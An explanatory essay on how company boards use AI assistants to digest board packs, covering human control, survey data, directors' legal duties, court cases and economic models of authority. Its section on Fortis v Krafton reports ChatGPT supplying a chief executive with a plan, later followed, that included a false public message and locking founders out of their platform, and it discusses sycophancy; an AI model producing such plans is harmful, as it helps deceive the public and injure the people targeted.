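# AI as an instrument of company directors: human control of AI advice and of the information it supplies

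## What would full domination of AI by directors mean?

A company's board of directors is the group of people who share the legal power to decide on its behalf and who answer for how they use it. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy, budgets and large transactions, and supervises the company's risks and accounts. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company day to day. Some executives also sit on the board, but many directors are non-executives, who hold no other post in the firm. Directors have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise their papers, analyse risks and test proposals before they vote. The usual assurance is that the AI remains an instrument under the directors' control. Testing that assurance requires a definition of control that starts from how directors learn about their company.

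Non-executives see little of the company at first hand. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward thinking boards are using AI*, they typically meet a few times a year, and many sit on several boards. Most of what they know comes from the board pack, the papers they receive before each meeting, which management largely writes. *AI use by directors and boards*, by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes the chair of Australia's corporate regulator, who said in March 2025 that packs run from 200 to 900 dense pages. In Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), a survey of 701 people, most of them board members, 78% saw room for improvement in their board materials. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) says boards have relied on management to decide what information they receive as well as to carry out strategy. Jørgensen, who works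 for a board-software company, expects AI to narrow the information gap between boards and management by giving directors their own analysis.

### How an assistant turns a board pack into a summary

Decision-support AI is any AI system that informs or advises the person making a decision. For directors, this is usually an assistant built on a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The system's inputs are everything it works from, and its output is whatever it gives the user.

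The software first extracts the text from the pack's files, though tables, charts and scanned pages may be damaged or lost. It then adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the vendor or the company writes and the director may never see. A system prompt might set the length and tone of every answer, or limit answers to the documents supplied. Finally, the software adds the director's question.

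Some assistants pass the whole pack to the model along with these instructions. Others use retrieval, which splits the pack into short passages, scores each one for similarity to the question, and passes on only those that score best. A pack of 400 pages at 400 words a page holds 160,000 words. An assistant that retrieves twenty passages of 300 words gives the model 6,000 words, under 4% of the pack. The model then generates an answer from what it has received. The answer may include a statement that isn't in the pack or leave out one that matters, and still read just as well. Rewording the question can bring up different passages and a different answer.

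The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales uses a system of this general kind in its boardroom. AICD describes "Alice", a bot inside a closed ChatGPT environment that appears on an iPad at board meetings. It answers questions using the institute's current and past board papers, its constitution and policies, and property regulation. If it finds no answer there, it requests permission to use outside information. AICD reports that Alice does not yet contribute significantly to meetings.

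### What control would have to include

Martin Petrin, a scholar of company law, distinguishes three roles for AI on boards: assisted, advisory and autonomous. Software that shortens papers or drafts minutes is at the assisted end. An AI that recommends an answer to the question before the board is advisory, since the directors still vote, while an autonomous AI makes the decision itself. AICD places all the uses it describes at the lower end of a similar scale, where humans keep final authority. But assisting can easily become advising. A summary that opens with the expected savings from a merger and leaves the target's pension deficit to the last line works as a recommendation, even if the director only asked for a shorter version.

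The claim that directors control their AI may be legal (the AI has no authority to decide), causal (the AI does not determine the result) or normative (the AI should not determine the result). The legal claim is nearly always true at present. AICD notes that Australian law, like that of many other countries, allows only a natural person to discharge a director's duties. But a board can hold all the authority and still approve whatever the AI recommends, so the legal claim does little to support the causal one.

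The causal and normative claims are easy to confuse. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), a bulletin from a Canadian law firm, quotes the Federal Court of Australia's remark that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". The remark states a duty if "cannot" means "must not". It can also be read as a prediction about what happens when a tired director has 400 pages and a one-page summary, and evidence could prove that prediction wrong.

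Full domination is the condition in which the causal claim holds because humans have the AI in hand from start to finish. It breaks down into six conditions:

1. Directors choose whether to use the system at all.
2. They set its task.
3. They control its inputs.
4. They can check its output against something other than the output itself.
5. They can reject the output.
6. They are the real authors of the decision, which means that they exercise independent judgment: they weigh the matter personally, even when they end up following the advice.

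Boards do not meet this standard with their human helpers. Management selects what goes into the board pack, and few directors could rebuild an investment bank's valuation from its raw data. The standard is still fair for AI because people call AI a mere instrument of the board, which nobody says of a finance director or a bank. The comparison with human advisers is relevant to the more modest question of whether AI leaves directors with less control than they had before.

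### One question about an acquisition

Suppose a director receives a 400-page pack on a proposed acquisition. She asks the AI assistant in her board portal, the secure site where the company shares its board papers, whether the pack supports the acquisition. The assistant replies that it does, subject to some risk in combining the two businesses, and cites eleven pages.

She chose to ask, but if the portal had displayed a summary above the papers by default, she would have seen the output before deciding whether she wanted one. Expectations can also weaken this choice. Jørgensen suggests that AI may become a benchmark for reasonable diligence, and a director who fears blame for ignoring the tool is not entirely free in deciding to use it.

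The system prompt had already settled what kind of answer she would get, so her question set only part of the task. Her wording mattered too, because "support" is likely to pull up the passages that argue for the deal. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that a director at one acquisitive company has the AI argue against every deal, which is a very different task even with the same pack.

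A director has the least control over the inputs. Management proposed the deal and wrote the board pack, so an assistant that works from the pack alone can report only whether those papers support the proposal. AICD describes a partial remedy in a hypothetical case where directors have a board-only assistant that also holds old packs, minutes and strategic plans. While preparing to discuss an acquisition in Asia, they learn from the assistant that an earlier board had considered a similar one, and they ask management for a supplementary paper. The archive gives directors more information, although earlier executives will have written much of that too.

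The director can catch a false statement in minutes by checking the eleven cited pages, but the answer gives no page reference for something it omits. If page 312 discloses that the target's largest customer may leave after a change of ownership, and the answer doesn't mention this, she has to read the pack to find out. At two minutes a page, that takes more than thirteen hours, which is the time she hoped to save. AICD advises that directors must review the papers themselves and never treat a summary as a substitute. A director who follows this advice can check the answer properly, but the AI then provides a second reading of the papers without saving her time.

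A director is free to reject an AI's answer and vote no, but she will need to give her colleagues grounds, and if she has read only the answer, her only grounds are those it contains. Rejecting an answer probably also gets harder once the board has seen it. AICD recommends that directors give their views before anyone prompts an AI in a meeting, to avoid anchoring, the pull of a first opinion on later ones.

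Authorship is the least obvious of the six. Imagine that the assistant flags page 312. The director reads the page, judges the possible loss too great and votes no. Without the assistant, she would have missed the point and voted yes. The AI changed the result, but the decision is still hers. Now suppose she votes yes only because the assistant's answer was yes, and that she would have voted the same way had she read the pack. The AI changed nothing, yet she did not really make the decision. The causal claim therefore has to mean that the AI's output affects the vote only through her own judgment of the matter. It cannot mean that the AI makes no difference, because any useless tool would pass that test. Someone watching the meeting could not tell from the vote whether she had weighed the matter herself, since in both cases she raises a hand and the minutes record it.

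### How boards use AI now

Estimates of board use of AI run from 8% to 82%, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. Nasdaq, which sells board software, has its name on two easily confused surveys, the *Global Governance Pulse* and one from May 2026. Fasken gives figures for the second but no sample size. It appears to be the joint report with the Society for Corporate Governance that *AI in the Boardroom* (Morrison, 2026) announces, which combines a roundtable with a benchmarking survey. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) drew mainly on corporate secretaries and company lawyers. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of directors, conducted with the research arm of Diligent, another software vendor. *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026),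 a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, cites a 2025 survey of American directors by the accountancy firm PwC.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, Nov–Dec 2025 | 701 people, 73% of them board members | Whether the board uses AI tools for its board work | 8% use organisation-approved tools, 46% are evaluating, 34% have no plans for the next 12 months, 12% unsure |
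| Nasdaq, May 2026, as given by Fasken | Sample size not given | Use of AI in connection with board work | 10% use it, 46% are exploring, testing or planning, 40% have no current plans |
| Deloitte, Mar–Apr 2026 | Respondents from 92 public and 14 private companies | Whether, to their knowledge, directors used AI in meeting-related work in the past six months | 71% of public-company respondents unsure |
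| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | Own use of generative AI in board work in the past six months | 82%, up from 66% in September 2025 |
| PwC, 2025, as given by Bell | 638 US directors | Whether the board has incorporated AI into its oversight roles | 35% |

PwC's figure is the hardest to use, because a board that supervises the company's AI projects but never uses an AI tool could truthfully say that it has brought AI into its oversight role. The other figures are more consistent than they seem, because the low ones cover what boards have adopted as boards and the high one covers what individual directors do.

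Few whole boards have adopted AI, and those that have mostly use it for modest tasks. Birchall, citing *The Times*, writes that Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge an AI agent that supports its boardroom. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse matters before high-level meetings. In Nasdaq's *Pulse*, only about 56 of 701 people (8%) had boards that had approved AI tools, and 71% of that small group used them to summarise information.

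The 82% figure is also less significant than it looks, because it covers any use of AI in board work, such as reading up on an unfamiliar technology. Only about 30% of the directors surveyed had used AI to summarise board books or meeting materials. OnBoard (2026), also a vendor, reports 54% for summarising board books, reports or other documents, but counts only directors who already use AI. Among AI users only, Corporate Board Member's figure would be about 37%.

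AICD gives no percentages because it interviewed chairs, directors and experts rather than running a survey, but its interviews help to explain the gap. Several directors were using generative AI on their own to prepare for meetings, and few were following a process their board had agreed. Many directors have no access to the company's own AI systems, and some company policies forbid outside ones. Such unapproved use is called shadow AI. The Federal Court of Australia, in the judgment Fasken quotes, thought it "jejune" to deny that many directors prepare for meetings this way.

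It is unclear how much of this use involves confidential papers. In Corporate Board Member's survey, 49% had heard of board members using public or consumer tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case in which board materials had been put into a tool outside the approved environment. Both answers can be true if directors use ChatGPT for background but don't give it board papers. Directors also have reason not to mention a breach of confidentiality, and their colleagues may not know about it. Most of the corporate secretaries in Deloitte's survey, who run the board's paperwork, could not say what their directors do with AI.

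Approved tools give directors more control than shadow AI on some of the six conditions and less on others. Bell distinguishes systems that a company builds for itself, with tight control over data and security, from public ones such as ChatGPT, where the quality of the underlying data and the security are less certain. But control by the company will often mean control by management, whose staff may choose the documents and write the system prompt for an assistant meant to help directors question management. A director with a personal subscription avoids this, since she sets her own task and can add outside material, but she depends on a vendor's hidden instructions, and her colleagues cannot check an output they do not know exists. Fasken worries that reasoning from such outputs enters the board's deliberations covertly.

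Directors who don't use AI may still be reading its output. The most common uses of AI in the May 2026 Nasdaq survey were drafting executive summaries (67%) and summarising documents or background materials (65%), and some of Deloitte's respondents said the use they reported was by management or governance staff preparing the papers. Directors who receive such papers have not chosen the system or set its task, and may not know there is AI output to check. Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey had told directors to expect human review, source validation or accuracy checks of AI output, and 51% had no board-specific policy on AI.

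## What does company law require of directors who rely on AI?

Company law binds a board whether or not it has a policy on AI, but legislators wrote that law with human advisers in mind. Bell sees no move in Australia to change the Corporations Act because of AI, and the main provisions on directors' duties in Britain and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, are also older than chatbots. None of these provisions stops a director from using AI, but she may face difficulty when a decision has gone wrong and she has to show that she did her job.

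### Independent judgment and care

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may take and follow advice, as long as the final judgment is their own. The section makes exceptions for agreements by the company that validly restrict its directors' future discretion, and for conduct that the company's constitution authorises. A company might therefore try to write into its constitution that directors may follow an AI system, but they would still owe a separate duty of care.

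Australia has no section in those words, but Bell explains that its directors must still give decisions adequate consideration and keep their discretion, and that a director who acts blindly at someone else's direction breaches an equitable duty. He also cites an English judgment, *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), under which directors breach their duty if they let a forceful colleague dominate, "bamboozle" or manipulate them so far that they wholly give up their responsibility to stay informed and supervise the company. Bell thinks AI can bamboozle directors too, because its answers sound so sure.

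Directors can meet that standard fairly easily. A director who reads an AI summary, asks a couple of questions and votes in line with it has not wholly abdicated her role. But if she would have followed the summary whatever it recommended, she has not personally weighed the matter, and full domination requires her to. The *Raven* test catches abdication but would probably miss a director who takes part in the meeting and lets the AI decide her vote.

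The duty of care requires more of her. Section 174 of the British Act requires a director to meet two standards. One is the knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of a person in her role, and the other is the knowledge, skill and experience she actually has. A former software engineer is therefore expected to know more about how language models fail than a retired diplomat on the same board. Section 180(1) of the Australian Act requires the care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise in the director's office and in the company's circumstances. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, a law firm's note, calls this duty personal and non-delegable.

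Australian directors may rely on what management tells them without verifying it, until they know, or with ordinary care should know, of facts that make reliance unsafe. Another law firm's note, Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, calls such a fact a "red flag". Directors have less room to rely on others when the decision belongs to the board itself. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the shopping-centre group Centro had approved accounts that classed large short-term debts as long-term. Justice Middleton accepted that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts, but held that they must understand the accounts they approve and make further enquiries if something in them calls for it.

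In the earlier example, the director's AI assistant left out page 312, so she did not know of its warning that the target's largest customer might leave. Whether she should have known depends on whether ordinary care required her to read that page. The company still sent it to her, even though she used an assistant, and a court would probably treat her like any other director who had not read it. The assistant may even make her position worse, because she chose it and a court could ask why she trusted it with a decision that the board had to make itself.

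### ASIC v Bekier and the overloaded board pack

Directors might naturally reply that nobody can read 900 pages properly. Directors of Star Entertainment Group, an Australian casino operator, made an argument of this kind in *ASIC v Bekier*, which Bell describes as the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, had sued eleven of Star's executives and directors under section 180(1) over Star's dealings with its main bank and with junkets, businesses that bring high-spending gamblers to casinos.

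On 5 March 2026, the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. ASIC (2026) reports that Martin allowed Star to give its bank misleading statements that hid customers' use of China Union Pay cards to gamble, and that neither she nor Bekier told the board. Customers had used these cards to obtain over $900 million from the bank's cash machines at Star's premises between 2013 and 2019. Bright Law's *Financial Services and Credit Case Notes June 2026* (2026) records that, in a later judgment, the court disqualified Bekier from managing companies for six years and Martin for seven, and imposed penalties of $700,000 and $400,000 respectively. Ashurst notes that ASIC failed to prove any part of its case against the non-executive directors.

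The directors argued that it was unreasonable to expect them to review so many board papers, and the court heard submissions about information "buried" in the packs. AICD's *AI and board reporting* suggests that packs grow because, as well as informing the board, they protect the people who prepare them from later accusations of leaving something out.

Justice Lee responded to the complaint about volume by citing the point in *Healey* that a board can control the information it receives. Directors who get 900 pages can send them back and ask for 90. Corrs, also a law firm, describes the same shift in *Information oversight and modern duty of care*. In cases about directors' liability, the question is increasingly whether a board has put itself in a position to receive the information it needs. An AI summary makes a long pack easier to deal with, which removes a reason for directors to complain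 about its length. Bell asks whether directors' access to AI will encourage management to send longer papers.

The judge discussed AI from paragraph 390. He thought that any use of AI by directors should be "controlled and transparent", and that boards should adopt formal policies "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use". He said that chairs and company secretaries have a critical part in keeping the roles of board and management distinct. He wrote that AI was already changing how directors receive and analyse material, and that it was their responsibility to see that this happened properly. Bell endorses the passage.

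These remarks are obiter dicta, comments the judge did not need to make to decide the case, so other judges may follow them but don't have to. ASIC's claims were about money laundering, junkets and a bank, and no one's liability depended on the use of AI. The result doesn't show that a director can satisfy her duty with an AI summary, or that she breaches it by using one. The non-executives won without using AI, so the case is also poor evidence that directors need it to cope with large packs. Mallesons thinks the judgment applied settled law and added no new duties.

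ASIC's position is less tentative than the case law. In a 2024 report that Bell quotes, ASIC told directors to be aware of how much they rely on AI-generated information to carry out their duties, and of the foreseeable risks. In its corporate plan for 2025–26, ASIC signals enforcement action over "poor use of AI".

### Can an AI output count as advice?

No director can check everything herself, so many company laws include "safe harbours", which protect directors who rely on others. The two most relevant here are section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law and section 189 of the Australian Corporations Act.

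| Element | Delaware, section 141(e) | Australia, section 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information counts | The company's records; its officers, employees and board committees; any other person with the right professional or expert competence | Employees; professional advisers and experts; other directors and officers; committees on which the director did not serve |
| What the director must believe | Reasonably, that the matter is within an outside adviser's competence | On reasonable grounds, that an employee is reliable and competent, or that the matter is within an adviser's competence |
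| How the source came to advise | The company must have selected an outside adviser with reasonable care | No express condition |
| State of mind | Good faith | Good faith |
| The director's own work | No express condition | An independent assessment of the information or advice |
| Effect | Full protection | A presumption that the reliance was reasonable, which an opponent can rebut |

Suppose the director asked ChatGPT about the acquisition at home, on her own account. Section 189 does not cover her, because a chatbot is not an employee, an officer or a committee, and Bell points out that an expert under the Act has to be a person. Delaware's section does not cover her either, for additional reasons. It protects reliance on information presented to the corporation, and the chatbot presented its answer only to her. It also requires the company to have selected the adviser with care, and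 the company did not select the chatbot.

A paper that management wrote with AI is more likely to be covered by section 189, because an employee gives it to the board. The section covers information "given or prepared by" an employee. Read literally, that includes an AI forecast that the finance director merely passed on, since he gave it even if he prepared none of it. Protection then depends on what the director relying on the forecast believed about his competence, which Bell suggests may need to include competence in using AI responsibly. She may know that he is a careful accountant but not whether he checks a language model's output.

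If she doesn't know that he used AI, her belief in his competence may be reasonable. This gives boards an incentive not to ask. Bell's suggested policy would remove that incentive by requiring management to tell the board whether it used AI in preparing reports, advice or recommendations, how it obtained and verified the AI-generated information, and whether it considers that information reliable. A director who has received such a statement can't plead ignorance, but she has better grounds for relying on the paper.

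The hardest case is an assistant that the company has licensed for the board. The company has at least selected it, perhaps with care. One could argue that the vendor is the adviser, since "person" in both legal systems can include a company. But an adviser must be competent in the matter at hand, and a software firm's expertise is in building language models. The firm has also expressed no view on whether a particular acquisition target is worth the price.

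In Delaware, a director might argue instead that she relied on the company's records, because the assistant answers from stored board papers. That argument is fairly strong when the assistant quotes a passage word for word, but weaker when it writes a summary, because a summary is new text. On this reading, a search tool that only quotes the papers would be legally safer than one that summarizes them.

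Australia's requirement of an independent assessment is a further obstacle to relying on AI. Bell asks how a director can make one when she does not know, and perhaps cannot know, what data an AI's answer is based on or how the system reached it. How serious this "black box" problem is depends on the output. If the AI gives only a score of 72 out of 100 for an acquisition, she has nothing to assess. But if its answer cites eleven pages, she can read them and judge whether they support it without understanding the model. Directors already assess a valuer's assumptions, arithmetic and record, though few could explain how his mind works. The problem remains serious when the AI omits something or makes a forecast without setting out its assumptions.

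A director does not break the law merely by falling outside a safe harbour. Section 189 only creates a presumption, and without it a court asks whether her reliance was reasonable in the circumstances. Using a chatbot to explain an accounting term would surely be reasonable, but relying on it to decide on a takeover would be much harder to justify. A safe harbour also does not always protect a director who falls within it. In *Brehm v Eisner* (2000), a case about the severance pay of a Disney executive, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways to defeat a claim of reliance on an expert. One is to show that the board overlooked an issue so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised. The loss of a takeover target's largest customer could well be such an issue.

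Britain has no general equivalent of these sections, but its courts reach a similar result through the duty of care. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), which followed the collapse of Barings Bank under one trader's losses, the court held that directors may delegate and trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but must keep supervising them. A British director who relied on AI would have no list of approved sources to cite, and would have to persuade a court that she had trusted the AI only to a reasonable extent and had monitored its performance.

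### Delegating to a system that is not a person

Relying on AI is different from delegating powers to it. Section 198D of the Australian Act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell concludes that directors have no power to delegate to AI, because an AI bot is none of these.

A board can still delegate to an employee who then uses AI. Under section 190, directors are responsible for what a delegate does as if they had done it themselves. They avoid this liability only if they believed, on reasonable grounds and in good faith, that the delegate was reliable and competent and would act in line with directors' duties, and if they made proper inquiry where circumstances called for it. Bell asks whether such a delegate must be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. He also asks whether a board has in substance delegated to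 AI if the employee simply lets AI do the work, in which case section 190 would not protect the directors. He answers neither question, saying that as a sitting judge he may have to decide such questions in court and that a lecture is not binding anyway.

Boards can hand over power without formally delegating it. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board. Vital had no vote, and Bell cites the scholar Florian Möslein's view that it wasn't really AI in today's sense. But the firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions unless Vital corroborated them. Bell finds this apparent veto hard to reconcile with a board's collective role in making decisions. A British director who agreed to such a rule would have difficulty complying with section 173, at least where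 she thought an investment sound but voted against it because the algorithm had not approved it.

Fewer parties can also be held liable when the dominant adviser is software. A person or company that runs another company from behind the scenes can be liable as a shadow director. Bell says an AI bot cannot, because it is not a legal person, but he leaves open whether its vendor or the company that uses it might be. Until a court decides otherwise, the human directors are responsible for a decision that AI shaped, even if they contributed little to it.

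### A conscious decision and the business judgment rule

Courts are reluctant to punish directors for honest decisions that turned out badly. The business judgment rule is the doctrine that courts do not second-guess an informed, good-faith business decision. Delaware judges begin by presuming that directors acted in this way, so the challenger has to prove otherwise. Britain has no such rule in statute, though its courts also tend to leave commercial decisions to directors. Australia wrote its version into section 180(2), which treats a director as having met her duty of care if she:

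- made the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose;
- had no material personal interest in the matter;
- informed herself to the extent she reasonably believed appropriate;
- rationally believed that the judgment was in the company's best interests.

According to Bell, current authority puts the burden of proving these elements on the director. AI advice mainly affects the last two of the four and the prior condition that the director made a judgment at all. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), Justice Austin held that the defence needs a decision "consciously made so that judgment has actually been exercised", so a director who never considered a question has made no business judgment about it. Bell thinks a director who blindly adopts an AI bot's recommendation is unlikely to have made a conscious decision, and he finds it "extremely doubtful" that she could use the defence.

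The standard for a rational belief is low. In *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills* (2018), Justice Elliott held that a belief is rational if some arguable reasoning supports it, even if the reasoning is unconvincing. Language models produce arguable reasoning on request, so a director who voted for an acquisition could defend her vote by producing an AI's answer that gives five reasons for it. Professor Andrew Godwin replies that the rationality has to be the director's own, and Bell adopts this view.

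If she read the five reasons, tested them against what she knows of the business and found them persuasive, they have become hers, just as a banker's reasons would. If she read only the word "yes", the reasons support the AI's answer but not her belief. However, she can read them after the lawsuit begins and sincerely believe they were what she thought at the time. Bell also worries that directors could lose this defence because the AI is a black box. That worry seems overstated where the output contains reasons a director can examine, because the rule concerns her reasoning, not the machine's.

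Directors must also inform themselves before they make a decision. In Delaware's best-known case on this duty, *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of their company after a twenty-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, without having read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent and could not rely on the business judgment rule. A board that approved a merger based on a one-page AI summary would be in a similar position, although if the summary drew on the whole agreement, the board could at least say so in its defence.

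Directors face less financial risk now than they did then. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies protect directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have done so. The protection does not cover bad faith. Careless reliance on AI will therefore seldom cost a Delaware director her own money, so the rule gives her little incentive to read the papers.

Scholars disagree about how AI should affect the rule. Katja Langenbucher, Geneviève Helleringer and Möslein focus on the information stage, where they see a heightened duty to be informed. Möslein, quoted by Bell, suggests that the duty to act on an informed basis may evolve into a duty to obtain AI predictions, which is a step towards the claim that directors must use AI. Maria Lillà Montagnani and Maria Lucia Passador focus on who makes the judgment, and hold that courts are justified in deferring only where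 AI mediates human judgment.

These positions can lead to different verdicts on the same board. One director might consult three AI systems, study their data and error rates, and then vote as two of them recommend without weighing the deal herself. Another might use a single assistant to find passages in the board pack, know little about how it works, argue with her colleagues for an hour and vote on her own view. The first has done far more to inform herself, but only the second has clearly used AI to support a human judgment. Australian law as Bell describes it requires both information and judgment, so the first would have to explain why she didn't weigh the deal, and the second why she knew so little about the assistant.

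Montagnani and Passador's condition fits better with the usual reasons for deference. Courts defer because shareholders chose the directors to take business risks, and because judges know less about business than directors do. Neither reason applies if no director made the judgment. A heightened duty to be informed is harder to reconcile with Chancellor Allen's observation, in the Delaware *RJR Nabisco* litigation of 1989, that deciding how much information is prudent is itself a business judgment, of a kind that courts are poorly equipped to make. On that view, the board would normally decide whether to consult one more AI tool, or any at all. Bell thinks directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have consulted appropriate AI programs, especially where a decision involves large volumes of data. But for him the core question remains whether they have enough reliable information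 to decide, and he doubts that they must search everything AI could find.

### Fortis v Krafton: a chief executive with a chatbot

*Bekier* dealt with AI only in passing. Eleven days later, after a three-day trial, a Delaware court decided *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026). That case involved a chatbot, although its user was a chief executive and the dispute was about a contract. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million plus an earnout, a further payment that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum payment of $250 million, reached at revenue of about $150 million. The contract left operational control with the two founders and their colleague Ted Gill, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause.

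By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2*, and Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover". On 2 June his head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that dismissing the three men for cause would probably not remove the earnout and might expose Krafton to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and told Park it had said the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

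He persisted and, at the chatbot's suggestion, formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also got a strategy from ChatGPT in case there was no deal. It included a public message about quality and the trust of fans, locking the studio out of its publishing platform, and compiling material for a legal defence. Will finds that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans which falsely stated that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game. It locked the studio out of Steam, where the studio sold its PC games. On 1 July it sent all three men termination letters.

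Will held that Krafton had dismissed them without cause and had wrongly taken operational control. She reinstated Gill as the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by as long as he had been out of office. She left damages to a second phase.

The decision would have been the same if a consultant had written the plan, because the breach was Krafton's treatment of the three men. Krafton was the defendant, not Kim, and Will did not rule on whether Kim had breached any duty as a director. She also did not have to consider a board that relied on AI for a vote. The case therefore gives no guidance on safe harbours or the business judgment rule, though a director whose own colleague had warned him of the legal risk would probably struggle to claim good-faith reliance.

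Bell quotes a law firm's comment that the episode may illustrate sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they appear to want to hear. The record supports this only in part. ChatGPT's first answer was unwelcome, as it agreed with Park's doubts about escaping the earnout. It produced the plan after Kim asked what to do if negotiations failed, so the plan followed from the task he set. By the standard of full domination, Kim had a good deal of control, since he chose the system, set its task and was free to reject its output. The chatbot gave him a way to carry on after a colleague had advised caution. A board might have stopped him if he had brought it both Park's warning and the chatbot's plan.

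Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, but enough survived for Will to compare the plan with what Krafton did. Bell notes that legal privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with lawyers out of court, did not protect the chatbot's output. He expects regulators and litigants to seek records of directors' own AI use in the same way. A director who privately asks a chatbot about a deal before voting on it should assume that opposing counsel may question her about the exchange.

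## Who really decides when AI supplies the information?

No AI has a vote on a board, and directors can reject anything it recommends. People who call AI a mere instrument usually have this veto in mind. But a director can only use the veto well if she can tell which proposals to reject, and some of the information she needs for that now comes from AI. Rulers who depended on their officials for information had much the same problem long before computers.

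### The monarch as an amateur

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, an essay published after his death in 1920, describes officials who ignored royal decrees because they regarded them as "the occasional ideas of a dilettante". An absolute monarch could overrule any official, but he depended on officials for everything he knew about the state. Weber writes that the Russian tsar could seldom achieve anything lasting that displeased his bureaucracy. A constitutional king had less formal power but could control his experts better, because he learned things from public criticism that his officials did not tell him.

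Weber also calls bureaucracy "a power instrument of the first order" for whoever controls it. But calling something an instrument does not establish who is in charge, because the same officials could serve a ruler who understood their work and lead one who didn't.

Power also came from sources other than knowledge. Weber notes that company supervisory boards in his day often dominated their firms without much special expertise, because they represented powerful interests such as the banks that had lent the company money. Most non-executives today don't have a lender's power over the company. Monarchs could also replace awkward officials easily, since others were waiting for promotion. A modern board can likewise dismiss a chief executive or cancel a software licence, but it first has to notice that something is wrong.

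### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of this problem. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. One of their examples is a board and its management.

In the model, management looks for a project and the board has the right to choose. The possible projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would do serious damage, so nobody wants to pick at random. The board learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. Management does the same with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best. If only management is informed, it is rational for the board to approve management's favourite, because on average that project is worth something to the company.

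Management has real authority when it is informed and the board is not. If the board is informed with probability E and management with probability e, this happens with probability (1−E)e. When E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, management chooses the project 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), while the board holds all the formal authority. If the board raises E to 0.6 and e stays the same, the figure halves to 36%, although nobody's legal powers have changed.

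Management would probably put in less effort if the board were better informed, because it investigates in the hope of getting its favourite project approved, and a well-informed board makes that less likely. In the model, e therefore falls as E rises. Suppose the cost of management's effort grows with the square of that effort. Then raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts e from 0.9 to 0.45. Management's real authority drops to 0.18, but the chance that nobody is informed, and nothing goes ahead, rises from 8% to 22%. On these figures, the company is worse off if management's favourite is worth more than about 74% as much to it as the best project, even before counting the directors' time. A board that trusts its managers may therefore have good reason to leave some of the investigating to them.

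In this model, an AI assistant raises E if it points a director to the warning on page 312 and she reads it. If the assistant only tells her that the deal looks sound, and she can't judge whether that is right, E doesn't change. She then has a second agent, and some of management's real authority may have passed to it.

A Hoover Institution paper optimistically suggests that AI could improve the volume, type and quality of the information boards receive. It cites a Deloitte study from about twenty years ago that found a gap between the information directors considered important and the information they got. But more information helps only if directors can absorb it. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal with too many matters under her authority loses effective control and approves many poor projects. They also say that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have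 to rubber-stamp the annual report.

A board that lacks information can still use its veto to obtain some. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who knows that one of the serious candidate projects would lose money but not which one. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the losing project. This works if the evidence is "hard", meaning she can verify it. A board can check an AI answer that quotes the clause on change of ownership, but not an unexplained forecast of next year's sales.

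### How an honest report can steer a vote

Aghion and Tirole's board defers because it knows too little. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a decision-maker can be steered even if she reasons perfectly and knows that someone designed her information to influence her. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case and must report the full result to the judge. The example also applies to a board, with the same numbers.

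Suppose 30 of every 100 projects management proposes are sound. The board approves a project if it is at least 50% likely to be sound, and management wants every project approved. With no report, the board rejects them all, since each is only 30% likely to be sound. With a complete and accurate report, it approves the 30 sound ones.

Management can do better by designing a report that recommends all 30 sound projects and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. When the board sees a recommendation, it works out that 30 of the 60 recommended projects are sound, which is exactly 50%, so it approves. If the board would hesitate at exactly 50%, the report could recommend 29 unsound projects instead. Management wins approval 60% of the time, even though the board reasons correctly.

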